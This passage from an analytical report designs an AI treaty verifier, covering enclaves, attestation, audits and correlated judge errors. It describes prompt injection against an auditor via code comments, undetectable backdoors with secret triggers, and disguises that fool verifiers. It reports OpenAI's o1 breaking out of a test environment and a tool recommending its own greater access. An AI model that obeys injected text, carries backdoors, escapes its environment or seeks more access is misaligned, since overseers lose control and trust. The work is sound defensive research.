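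They also advise asking questions whose correct answer does not depend on whether people hear it. A and B's questions meet this standard, since nothing the verifier says can change whether a job loaded an unlisted model last Tuesday. This is a good reason to ask the verifier only about past records, never for forecasts. Its builders should likewise score it on trial jobs with known answers, never on how the two states reacted, because a verifier rewarded when disputes ended quickly would learn to answer "compliant".

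### A predictor with no goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle has goals and try to make them harmless. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a powerful system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways that people could lose control of it. Scientist AI restricts the last two, for redundancy. It has no preferences about the world, and its only action is to compute probabilities.

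Scientist AI's first part generates theories that might explain the data. Its second part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Suppose a script has two equally likely explanations, and it secretly trains a model in only one of them. Ordinary training can produce a system that confidently picks either explanation. Scientist AI should report a 50 per cent probability that the script secretly trains a model, which a verifier's filter could turn into "cannot tell".

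In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how to train such a system. They would label most human text as claims, so that the system learns "this person wrote X" and has to estimate separately whether X is true. This would suit a verifier, because a comment calling a file "rainfall" shows only what A's engineer wrote. They also require "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a version of the predictor for the effects of its answers. Even choosing between two saved versions by how well they performed in use would break this rule.

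The paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The safety case depends on arguments that R and C are both small. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident, and C should be small because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

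The first argument is weaker for a treaty verifier, because one wrong answer of "compliant" may be enough to hide a violation. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or inputs written to deceive the system, and A and B have to worry about all three. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the labelling of claims must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions that still need experimental tests. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, anyone who builds a verifier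 has to use an ordinary language model and restrict what it can do.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that such tools will lose out to agents.

One reason to remove human overseers is economic. If an overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Removing the overseer removes that limit, and the incentive to do so grows as the software improves. Overseers can also start to do harm. In contests between teams of humans and chess programs, Gwern writes, the humans at first improved the programs' play, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided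 the games.

The other reason is that agents learn and reason better. A system that chooses which data to examine and how long to think about each part can reach a better answer with less work than one that follows a fixed procedure. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when not to act, because an agent that doesn't act is a tool.

That proof measures only performance. A and B also need to know that their verifier cannot act, and they can't be sure of that with an agent that merely chooses not to. The economic argument is also weak for them, because they release one answer a week and would gain little from saving a few hours of human review. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

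The argument about intelligence is harder to dismiss, but many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which part of an input to study and when to stop, take place within a computation. Opening another file in a closed folder is a similar choice. A verifier can make such choices, and get much of the benefit, without any power over the outside world.

Language models may be harder to keep passive than programs such as spreadsheets, which have stayed passive for decades without losing their users. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven, and that companies make them agentic because customers want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. A and B will probably have to start with a model that its developer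 trained to use tools and pursue tasks. They should therefore remove the tools and connections from its surroundings rather than rely on an instruction to stay passive.

A tool may also recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. If A and B asked their verifier how to improve inspections, it might honestly suggest giving itself more access, so they should ask someone else that question.

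### Agentic Witnessing

Agentic Witnessing, a system that Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency described in April 2026, gives its true-or-false auditor considerable freedom inside an enclave but very little outside it. The checking party's software agent writes the questions, the checked party's agent serves the files, and the auditor, a third agent, sits between them in the enclave.

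An audit runs as follows:

1. The checked party signs the ticket that sets the limits, starts the auditor and checks its attestation. It then fingerprints every file and signs the list of fingerprints.
2. The checking party's agent receives a broad request, such as whether the code implements a certain paper, and breaks it into true-or-false questions. It chooses each question in light of the previous answer.
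3. For each question, the auditor plans its own search. It has three tools, which let it list files, read a file and search the collection.
4. The auditor and the checked party both add every request and reply to a running fingerprint, and each signs it.
5. The auditor gives one of its four answers. The checked party countersigns to confirm that it showed this evidence, and the checking party receives the answer with a certificate but no reasons.
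6. At the end, the auditor writes a full log of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the checked party can open it.

The running fingerprint is a hash chain:

H<sub>i</sub> = Hash(H<sub>i−1</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)

Here q<sub>i</sub> is the auditor's request, a<sub>i</sub> is the reply, and the chain begins with the fingerprints of the files and the ticket. Changing any request or reply would change every later value, so neither side can alter the audit record unnoticed.

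Rowstron first had the system audit its own code. Six broad questions took just over an hour. An early run found that the code lacked the limit on questions described in the draft paper, because Rowstron had not yet coded it. Rowstron began using the auditor to check the code against the paper.

In the main test, the system answered five broad questions about the code of each of 21 papers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and needed 23 to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 needed more than 40, the limit in Rowstron's example budget. The auditor averaged about 9 to 28 requests per small question, depending on the project.

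The auditor gave five answers other than the expected "yes" when asked whether the code matched the paper and whether it could have produced the paper's results. In one project, the auditor found the code that makes scheduling decisions but not the operating system changes that would carry them out. Another paper described an Android version that was missing from the published code. These findings are useful, and a reader who checked only the file names could easily have missed them. The auditor also doesn't seem to have been agreeing with whatever it was asked, since it answered only "no" to these two questions when given the wrong papers.

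As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding assistant, Gemini CLI, full access to the same code and papers. It agreed with every verdict on whether the code matched the paper, but disagreed with 11 of the 63 verdicts on completeness, quality and cryptography. In one project, it found that the source files were empty skeletons. Because the auditor keeps no memory between questions, it had concluded that the system was missing but then judged the code complete and of prototype quality. In another project, the auditor had reported insecure cryptography that the assistant could not find. The comparison is not fully independent, and the two systems could share some mistakes, because both used Google's Gemini and the assistant had access to the auditor's verdicts.

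The auditor's main weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in the data it reads. A checked party could add a comment to its code telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. But the fingerprints force the checked party to plant any such text before the audit starts, and the hash chain preserves a signed record of it. Rowstron hopes the risk of later exposure will deter cheating.

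That might work between two companies under the same courts, where a judge could compel a cheat to hand over the log. Neither A nor B could count on such a judge, and without one, the checking party can read the log only if the cheat cooperates. A and B would do better to put injected instructions in some of their trial jobs and see whether the verifier obeys them. They could also have a second, differently trained model examine a share of the real jobs.

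Rowstron also used TLA+ to explore the protocol's possible sequences of events, including one in which the checked party shows different versions of a file, and Tamarin to search for ways that an attacker on the network could learn the files or forge a result. Both formal tools confirmed the properties that Rowstron wanted. These checks show that the record of an audit is sound, but they cannot show that the model reached the right verdict.

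### Free inside and narrow outside

Agentic Witnessing suggests that a verifier can act as an agent internally while its output stays narrow, at least when the goal is to keep secrets from the checking party. The auditor can output only one of four words, so the bound on leakage holds however freely the auditor explores.

For this to work, everything the model interacts with has to be "inside". Rowstron's tests did not meet this condition, because the model ran remotely and the files left the checked party's control. The design also allows a smaller, less capable model to run entirely within the enclave. A and B would have to run the model locally, since neither would send its data-centre logs to a foreign company.

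File requests sent out to the checked party could teach it what makes the auditor suspicious and help it practise better disguises. The closed folder prevents this by serving files from within the sealed environment.

Restricting the verifier's output does not make its answer correct. An auditor that explores more finds more evidence, but it also reads more text that the checked party may have written to mislead it. A and B can reduce this risk by limiting each search to one job's folder and starting the auditor afresh for each job. Instructions hidden in one job's files then cannot affect the verdict on another.

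In Agentic Witnessing, an AI agent outside the enclave chooses the questions. This lets the agent pursue a broad request, but also lets it steer the questions toward a secret. A and B replace that agent with the signed list, so their verifier chooses only how to search for the answers.

### Separating the finding from the penalty

The sixth power, triggering a penalty, is dangerous even if the verifier has none of the others. Suppose A and B limit false alarms to one week in twenty for each state. Over 52 weeks, two honest states would still see about five false alarms in total, and if each one automatically shut down a data centre, all five shutdowns would be wrongful. If human reviewers caught nine out of ten false alarms first, there would be about one wrongful shutdown every two years.

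Anthropic made a similar separation with Clio, a tool it introduced in December 2024 to group large numbers of user conversations by topic and reveal patterns, including misuse. The company said at the time that it did not use Clio's output for automated enforcement, such as suspending accounts, because the tool might flag harmless conversations. A finding could still prompt an investigation.

Scientist AI, by contrast, lets the machine's finding take effect automatically. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and a separate layer compares the estimate with limits that people have set. That layer then allows the installation, holds it back or asks for human approval. Holding back a patch for a day usually does little harm, but shutting down a country's data centre does far more and could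 start a crisis, so A and B should leave that decision to people.

An automatic penalty has the advantage that B's government can't choose to ignore a violation. Without one, B might overlook a violation because it wants a trade deal with A, and if A expects this, the verifier will deter very little. A and B can keep some of the benefit by automating only steps that are easy to reverse. For example, the agreement could say that every "not compliant" answer opens an inquiry within 48 hours, and that neither government may cancel the inquiry. A violation would continue a few days longer than under an automatic shutdown, which matters little if the target is a training run that lasts months.

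The parties can also undo the separation through the terms of their agreement, without physically connecting the verifier to anything. If the agreement required officials to impose sanctions within a day of a "not compliant" answer, the verifier would in effect be imposing them. The officials need the time and authority to reach a different conclusion, and access to evidence beyond the verifier's answer.

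Even then, the reviewers may stop using their judgement. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversaw American military drones into rubber stamps, and compares overseers who lose their skills to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. Reviewers who have seen a verifier be right 50 times will be tempted to approve its 51st alarm without reading it. A and B could have the reviewers write down their reasons for each decision, and occasionally send them a practice case in which the alarm is known to be false.

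## Letting each party inspect the code, the model and the hardware

Fixed questions, short answers and a lack of tools protect states A and B only if the machine in the data centre has these limits. Each state needs to know that the verifier can't leak that state's records, which warhead inspectors call certification, and that the answers about its rival are genuine, which they call authentication. The states can inspect the specification, the software, the model's weights and the hardware, each harder to check than the one before.

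The specification is the file that both states sign before the checks begin. Anyone can read it, so inspection can settle what the parties agreed, provided the file is complete. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed the danger of settings outside the fingerprinted program that change what it does. For A and B, a setting for the maximum file length could make the verifier skip the end of every long script. The signed file therefore has to list every setting and its value. It also needs an exact rule for fingerprinting the model, because a rule that doesn't fix the order of the model's numbers could give two different models the same fingerprint.

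### From source code to attestation

Both states can read the verifier's source code, but a computer runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. B can't tell from the binary whether it came from the code B read. Compiling the code again and comparing the results often doesn't help, because compilers may insert details such as the date, which give two untampered builds of the same code different fingerprints.

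A reproducible build removes these differences. The developers specify the exact version of the compiler and of every library and build script, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same file, bit for bit. A and B would each build the verifier on their own computers and compare the files' fingerprints. Trask and colleagues point out that if someone substitutes a different program, it takes only one honest person to rebuild the original and publish the mismatch. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual, and that many developers let a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build and sign the program instead. Two companies might accept relying on such a service, but two rival states probably wouldn't.

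Measurement takes place when the machine starts. The chip fingerprints the first piece of software before running it, that software fingerprints the next piece, and so on up to the verifier itself. A protected register combines the results:

R<sub>i</sub> = Hash(R<sub>i−1</sub>, Hash(L<sub>i</sub>))

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th layer of software, and a change to any layer changes the final value.

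The parties then receive that value in an attestation report, along with the chip's signature, a fresh nonce and a temporary public key that the enclave created when it started. Each state compares the value with the one from its own rebuild. If they match, the state encrypts its records with the temporary key, so that only the enclave it has just checked can read them.

These checks establish only which software started in one enclave. An intruder who found a flaw in the operating system could still alter the verifier afterwards, so designers remove everything the machine doesn't need, such as remote login. The owner could also run different software in a second enclave on the same machine. Gloria Z estimates that a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide 1 per cent of its capacity this way and use it to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in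 about 100 days. A and B can use attestation to protect the verifier, but they still need the records of network traffic to find undeclared jobs.

### Proofs for small programs

Even if the binary matches the source, reviewers may have missed a mistake in the source. Formal verification can rule out some mistakes. Someone writes down a property the program should have and proves mathematically that it holds for every possible input, not just the inputs a test would try, and a computer checks the proof. For A and B's output filter, the property could be that the filter only ever outputs one of the three permitted answers, whatever the model writes.

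Such proofs can take years of expert work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. But a filter that chooses among three answers has far less code than an operating system, and the properties it needs are narrow.

Cankaya expects formal proof to work only for very small systems. One of the paper's examples is TrustGuard, a circuit that checks another processor's output before releasing it. Its hardware description is 3,543 lines long, and A and B's filter could be much smaller. Nobody can formally prove that the language model recognises disguised weights, because nobody knows how to write that property as a formula.

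### The double-blind test of a Google DeepMind model

Trask and colleagues describe a pilot that is a good test of how much real organisations can inspect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied private test questions, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software that connected the two sides. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

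The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluators wanted to keep them from Google because a model trained on them could score well without being any safer. Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights.

The procedure works as follows:

1. One party starts an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
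2. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
4. Each party uploads its real material and code, and may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
5. A tool confirms that the blacked-out parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
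6. Each party reviews the other's visible code. Once both approve, the enclave runs it and releases the result to whichever parties they have chosen.

The pilot ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, both in their protected modes. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. The enclave therefore released far more than a few bits, which was acceptable because the evaluators needed the replies.

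Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent. They took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that the legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the computing.

The inspection had large gaps. Rewriting Gemini to run only on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and the tool could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system and the fingerprints to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But outsiders cannot rebuild individual versions, because each build requires a private signing key. The lowest layers of software in the processor are closed, so the parties had to trust the chip's maker for those. Google's own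 services also signed and checked the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, operated the machine and helped vouch for it. That may be good enough for an evaluator who mainly worries that test questions will slip into training data by accident, but not for B, which has to assume that A will cheat if it can.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a smaller system that any user can check after the audit. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the final score. When someone later uses the model, a second enclave confirms that this is the model that received the score. A and B could use a similar record to tie each weekly answer to the agreed model and questions.

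This prototype was expensive to run because Amazon's enclaves had no AI chips. Running a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable AI chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, still far above Nvidia's figure.

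### What the weights do not reveal

A fingerprint can prove that the verifier loaded exactly the weights that both states approved. But B can't learn how the model behaves by reading those weights, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together.

B mainly worries about a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If A's intelligence service had tampered with the model before the states adopted it, the verifier might judge every trial job correctly and still answer "compliant" whenever a script contained a certain odd line.

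*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a check in the model for a valid digital signature in unimportant parts of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The model approves any application that contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves normally. Only the company has the key that produces valid signatures, so the bank could test applications for years with practically no chance of finding one that exposes the backdoor.

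An expert who took that model apart might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a second backdoor, which stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method exactly but chooses the "random" starting numbers to contain a secret pattern. An inspector could tell them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

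The second construction covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that nobody had tested it on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to many layers. Their backdoor lets the trainer alter any input substantially while the model's output hardly changes. The clean and tampered models are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. However, the construction requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that don't amplify or shrink differences too much. Language models don't normally meet these conditions. Other researchers have a construction that does cover language models, but it depends on a form of code scrambling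 that is still far too slow to use.

The theory shows that no inspection method can work for every kind of network, so B can't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. But it doesn't show that A could hide an undetectable backdoor in a current language model.

Scanners find many of the backdoors that researchers plant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20 per cent. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and according to the paper, the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

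Microsoft's scanner lets the model write freely because it may reproduce a backdoor trigger it memorised in training. This works less well for triggers without fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

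Another method looks for traces of a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning, a last round of training, makes to a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A correction removed the false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. But the models were small, and A could choose a training method that no scanner's designer has tried.

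A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is operating. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Without information about the trigger, a simple probe of a model's internal activity distinguished cases where the model was about to misbehave from normal ones with a score above 99 per cent. A and B could run such a probe during every check, in addition to the trial jobs.

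They could also try to prevent backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training, or that several parties generate them together, and that the trainer then prove it followed the agreed method. This would make training much more expensive, and it helps only if the parties agree on the method and the data. Alternatively, A and B could adopt a model that a third country released before their negotiations began. Its developer would have had little reason to plan a backdoor for a treaty that didn't yet exist. The same reasoning supports using old chips for warhead inspection.

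### Open weights and the practice problem

If A and B choose an open model, both can scan it, test it and rerun its decisions, but both can also practise fooling it in private. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 makes the model overlook a hidden training run. A's engineers could try 100,000 disguises on their own copy and would probably find several that work. If they had to practise on the real verifier, their failures would show up in the weekly answers.

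*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers the same dilemma for an agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants who had the model could tailor their proposals to it, so Bicakci would keep the model and the scoring guide secret. An enclave would sign a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the proposal, the model and the guide. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the model, that the agency had used the declared model on the real proposal. Bicakci adds that attestation doesn't show that the score was a good one.

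An applicant has to accept a model that the agency chose, but A would never accept a secret model from B on the same terms. A might accept one inside a sealed room if the model could release only one answer a week, chosen from three options. Even then, B could have trained the model to raise a false alarm whenever it detected something valuable, and A could not examine the weights afterwards.

A better compromise may be to agree on ten open models and draw one at random for each job, after A has handed over the fingerprints of its records. A disguise that fooled eight of the ten would get past the verifier 80 per cent of the time on a single job, but the chance of it working on all of 20 jobs would be about 1 per cent. This works only if the models have different weaknesses, since a disguise that fools all ten will succeed every time.

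Bicakci also makes tricks harder by converting each proposal to a standard form before the model reads it. The software removes invisible characters and hidden text, and records what it removed. For A and B, it could delete the comments from every script and replace the names of files and variables with neutral ones, so a file called "rainfall" would become "file 7". A's engineers could still hide instructions to the model in the text that a program prints, but they would have fewer places to put them.

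### Enclaves in a rival's building

Inspection can establish less about the hardware than about the code or the model. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip during manufacture without adding components or changing its layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope, and a software update can't repair it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

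Attestation adds another dependence on the chipmaker. Anyone who obtained the keys that Intel or AMD uses to certify its chips could, in principle, forge a report for any software without owning a chip. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves but expects it to shrink. Several projects now publish the full designs of security chips, and one design, OpenTitan, is already used in Chromebooks. However, outsiders still can't see most of the manufacturing process.

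Enclaves have also failed in practice. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that extracted secrets from the current server enclaves of both Intel and AMD. The two companies replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and cameras, whose customers mainly fear a dishonest administrator or another customer's software. But A owns the building where its records are checked, and could work on the machine for months.

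If A broke into an enclave in its own data centre, it could steal the signing key and forge a "compliant" answer every week. It would learn little, since the records are its own. If the enclave were in B's territory instead, B could break in and read A's records.

A and B could run the same check on enclaves from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that each party could then choose which attestation to trust, but that one broken enclave would be enough to leak the data. If each of three enclaves has an independent 10 per cent chance of being broken, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all three are broken, which would allow a forged result to go undetected, and a 27 per cent chance that at least one is broken and can leak the data.

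### Three machines that have to agree

Cankaya's design keeps the repetition but doesn't rely on any enclave to hold the secrets. At least three machines sit in a guarded, isolated room inside A's data centre. A trusts one machine, B trusts another and a third party trusts a third. The machines come from different supply chains and run different software. Glass splitters, which both sides can inspect under a microscope, send every machine the same records. Each machine checks the records against their fingerprints, reruns the job and reaches its own verdict. Another set of splitters lets the machines compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree.

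Neither state has to trust the other's machine, because a false "compliant" can't get out unless B's machine also produces it, and a hidden message can't get out in the answer unless A's machine also produces it. However, any one machine can block the result. If A's machine didn't confirm a "not compliant", that week's result would be "cannot tell". A could block the result this way every time, so Cankaya has every disagreement lead to an investigation.

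Rerunning AI jobs takes fast, complicated chips that even their owner can't fully check. Cankaya therefore splits each machine into a very small trusted computer and a fast untrusted one. The small computer gives the fast one the inputs of a job but withholds the result that A recorded, so the fast one can't fake a match. The fast computer returns its own result, and the small one compares it with A's.

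The comparison requires results that are identical to the last bit. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, which leads to different rounding errors and can change a model's output. A therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together, so that the machines can reproduce the arithmetic exactly.

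Agreement means less when the machines judge a script. If all three run the same language model, they will give the same verdict even when the model is wrong, so agreement shows only that nobody tampered with the calculation. If they run different models, one may catch another's mistake. Suppose each model misjudges 1 per cent of jobs and their errors are independent. All three would be wrong about the same job only one time in a million, but at least one would be wrong about 89 of the 3,000 jobs each week, leaving the states with many disagreements to resolve.

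### When AI judges make the same mistakes

Software engineers have long known that separately written programs can fail together. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently written versions of a program, all built to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. AI models have even more in common, since their developers use similar data and training methods.

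If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0, every judge counts in full. At a correlation of 1, the whole panel is worth one judge.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies to a prompt.

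| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

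The third panel, which used strong models from three different companies, is the closest to what A and B would build. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, since they shared about as many errors as three models from Google did.

When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so judges might share fewer errors on a clearer task.

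Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that two equally good auditors both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that either one misses it. If each model misses 1 per cent of violations and the errors are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both miss about 1 in 180. The second model then catches fewer than half of the violations that the first one misses.

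The treaty case could be worse, because the judges in these studies made their mistakes without anyone trying to mislead them. A party trying to cheat would search for disguises that fool all three models at once. The studies concern the judgement of AI models, not the reliability of chips, so they don't weaken Cankaya's argument that separately built machines can expose a tampered calculation. However, machines with parts or code in common could still share a flaw.

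A and B can do better by mixing different kinds of checks. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, even though the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone. The small models would therefore be more useful for choosing which jobs to check again than for voting on the verdict.

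Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with known answers. A and B's trial jobs already provide such a set. If all three models miss the same disguised training run, a fourth model of the same kind will probably miss it too. The states would gain more from an ordinary program that reruns the job and measures its memory and computing use, because comments in the code can't influence that program's measurements.

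## Deleting the data after each check

Every week, a machine in the sealed room inside A's data centre reads 3,000 of A's job records. B trusts the machine, but A does not. If the machine kept the records, it would hold 156,000 after a year. It could still release only one answer a week, but anyone who later changed its questions, broke into it or took it away for repair could use the old records. This is one reason Shumailov and colleagues want a trusted model to be stateless. Another is that a model with a memory could treat a user differently because of earlier dealings. A verifier that remembered a suspicious job from March might judge April's jobs more harshly, and nobody could find the cause in April's records.

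### What stays behind

| What may remain | Example | What deletion means |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of A's scripts and weight files | Every copy in the room has to go. A's originals are a separate matter. |
| Working memory | The model's half-finished calculations on a script | The machine loses power or overwrites the memory. |
| Logs | The model's written reasoning, error messages, crash reports | It is safest never to write them to a disk. |
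| Model updates | Weights that changed because the model trained on A's records | The machine reloads the agreed weights from a read-only copy before each check. |
| Backups | An automatic snapshot of a disk | Engineers switch snapshots off, since deleting the original leaves them intact. |
| The answer | "Compliant", sent to B on Monday | Nobody can delete it, because B already has it. |

Model updates would be the hardest to undo, since nobody can identify which weights in a trained model hold a particular record. Shumailov and colleagues would prevent such updates by making the model unable to change its own weights, perhaps by building it into a dedicated chip.

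### Cutting the power or destroying the key

Ordinary working memory is volatile, so it loses its contents soon after it loses power. The simplest stateless verifier would have no writable disk and switch off after every check. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, according to Shumailov and colleagues, so their operators have to isolate the machine and turn it off and on again. A's guards can watch someone unplug the machine, but they can't see whether it contains a battery or a small flash chip that keeps its contents without power.

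Destroying an encryption key is faster and also works for disks. An enclave's temporary memory key disappears when the enclave stops. Trask and colleagues explain that software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. Once those keys are gone, even terabytes of data on the disk are unreadable, though the encrypted data are still there.

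Destroying the key is weaker evidence of deletion than it seems. An attacker who extracted the key while the enclave was running could copy the disk and decrypt it later. Attestation wouldn't reveal the theft, because it shows only which program started. Shumailov and colleagues also note that the H100 and H200 don't protect the confidentiality of data in their own memory as processor enclaves do. A language model does most of its work in that memory, and destroying the processor's key has no effect on data there that were never encrypted with it.

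### Filling the memory with random numbers

A proof of secure erasure lets the other party test whether a machine has erased its data. The machine fills all its memory with unpredictable numbers. A challenger then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time to reply. If the replies are correct and prompt, the machine must have been storing the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

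The engineering firm Amodo Design has been testing the method, and samdorey reports the results in *Memory Wipes*. Amodo and Cankaya both want to use it on the checked party's servers, so that no undeclared training run can survive from one period to the next. For the machine that B trusts in the sealed room, the roles would be reversed, and A would send the challenges.

The challenger could supply the random numbers over a network, but filling a rack of servers with 500 terabytes would take two to three hours on a fast link. Amodo instead has the machine generate the numbers from a short seed. This opens a way to cheat, because the machine could keep A's records, throw the numbers away and recompute whichever ones A asks for. To make that too slow, each number depends on others:

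L(*n*) = Hash(*n*, L(p<sub>1</sub>), …, L(p<sub>k</sub>))

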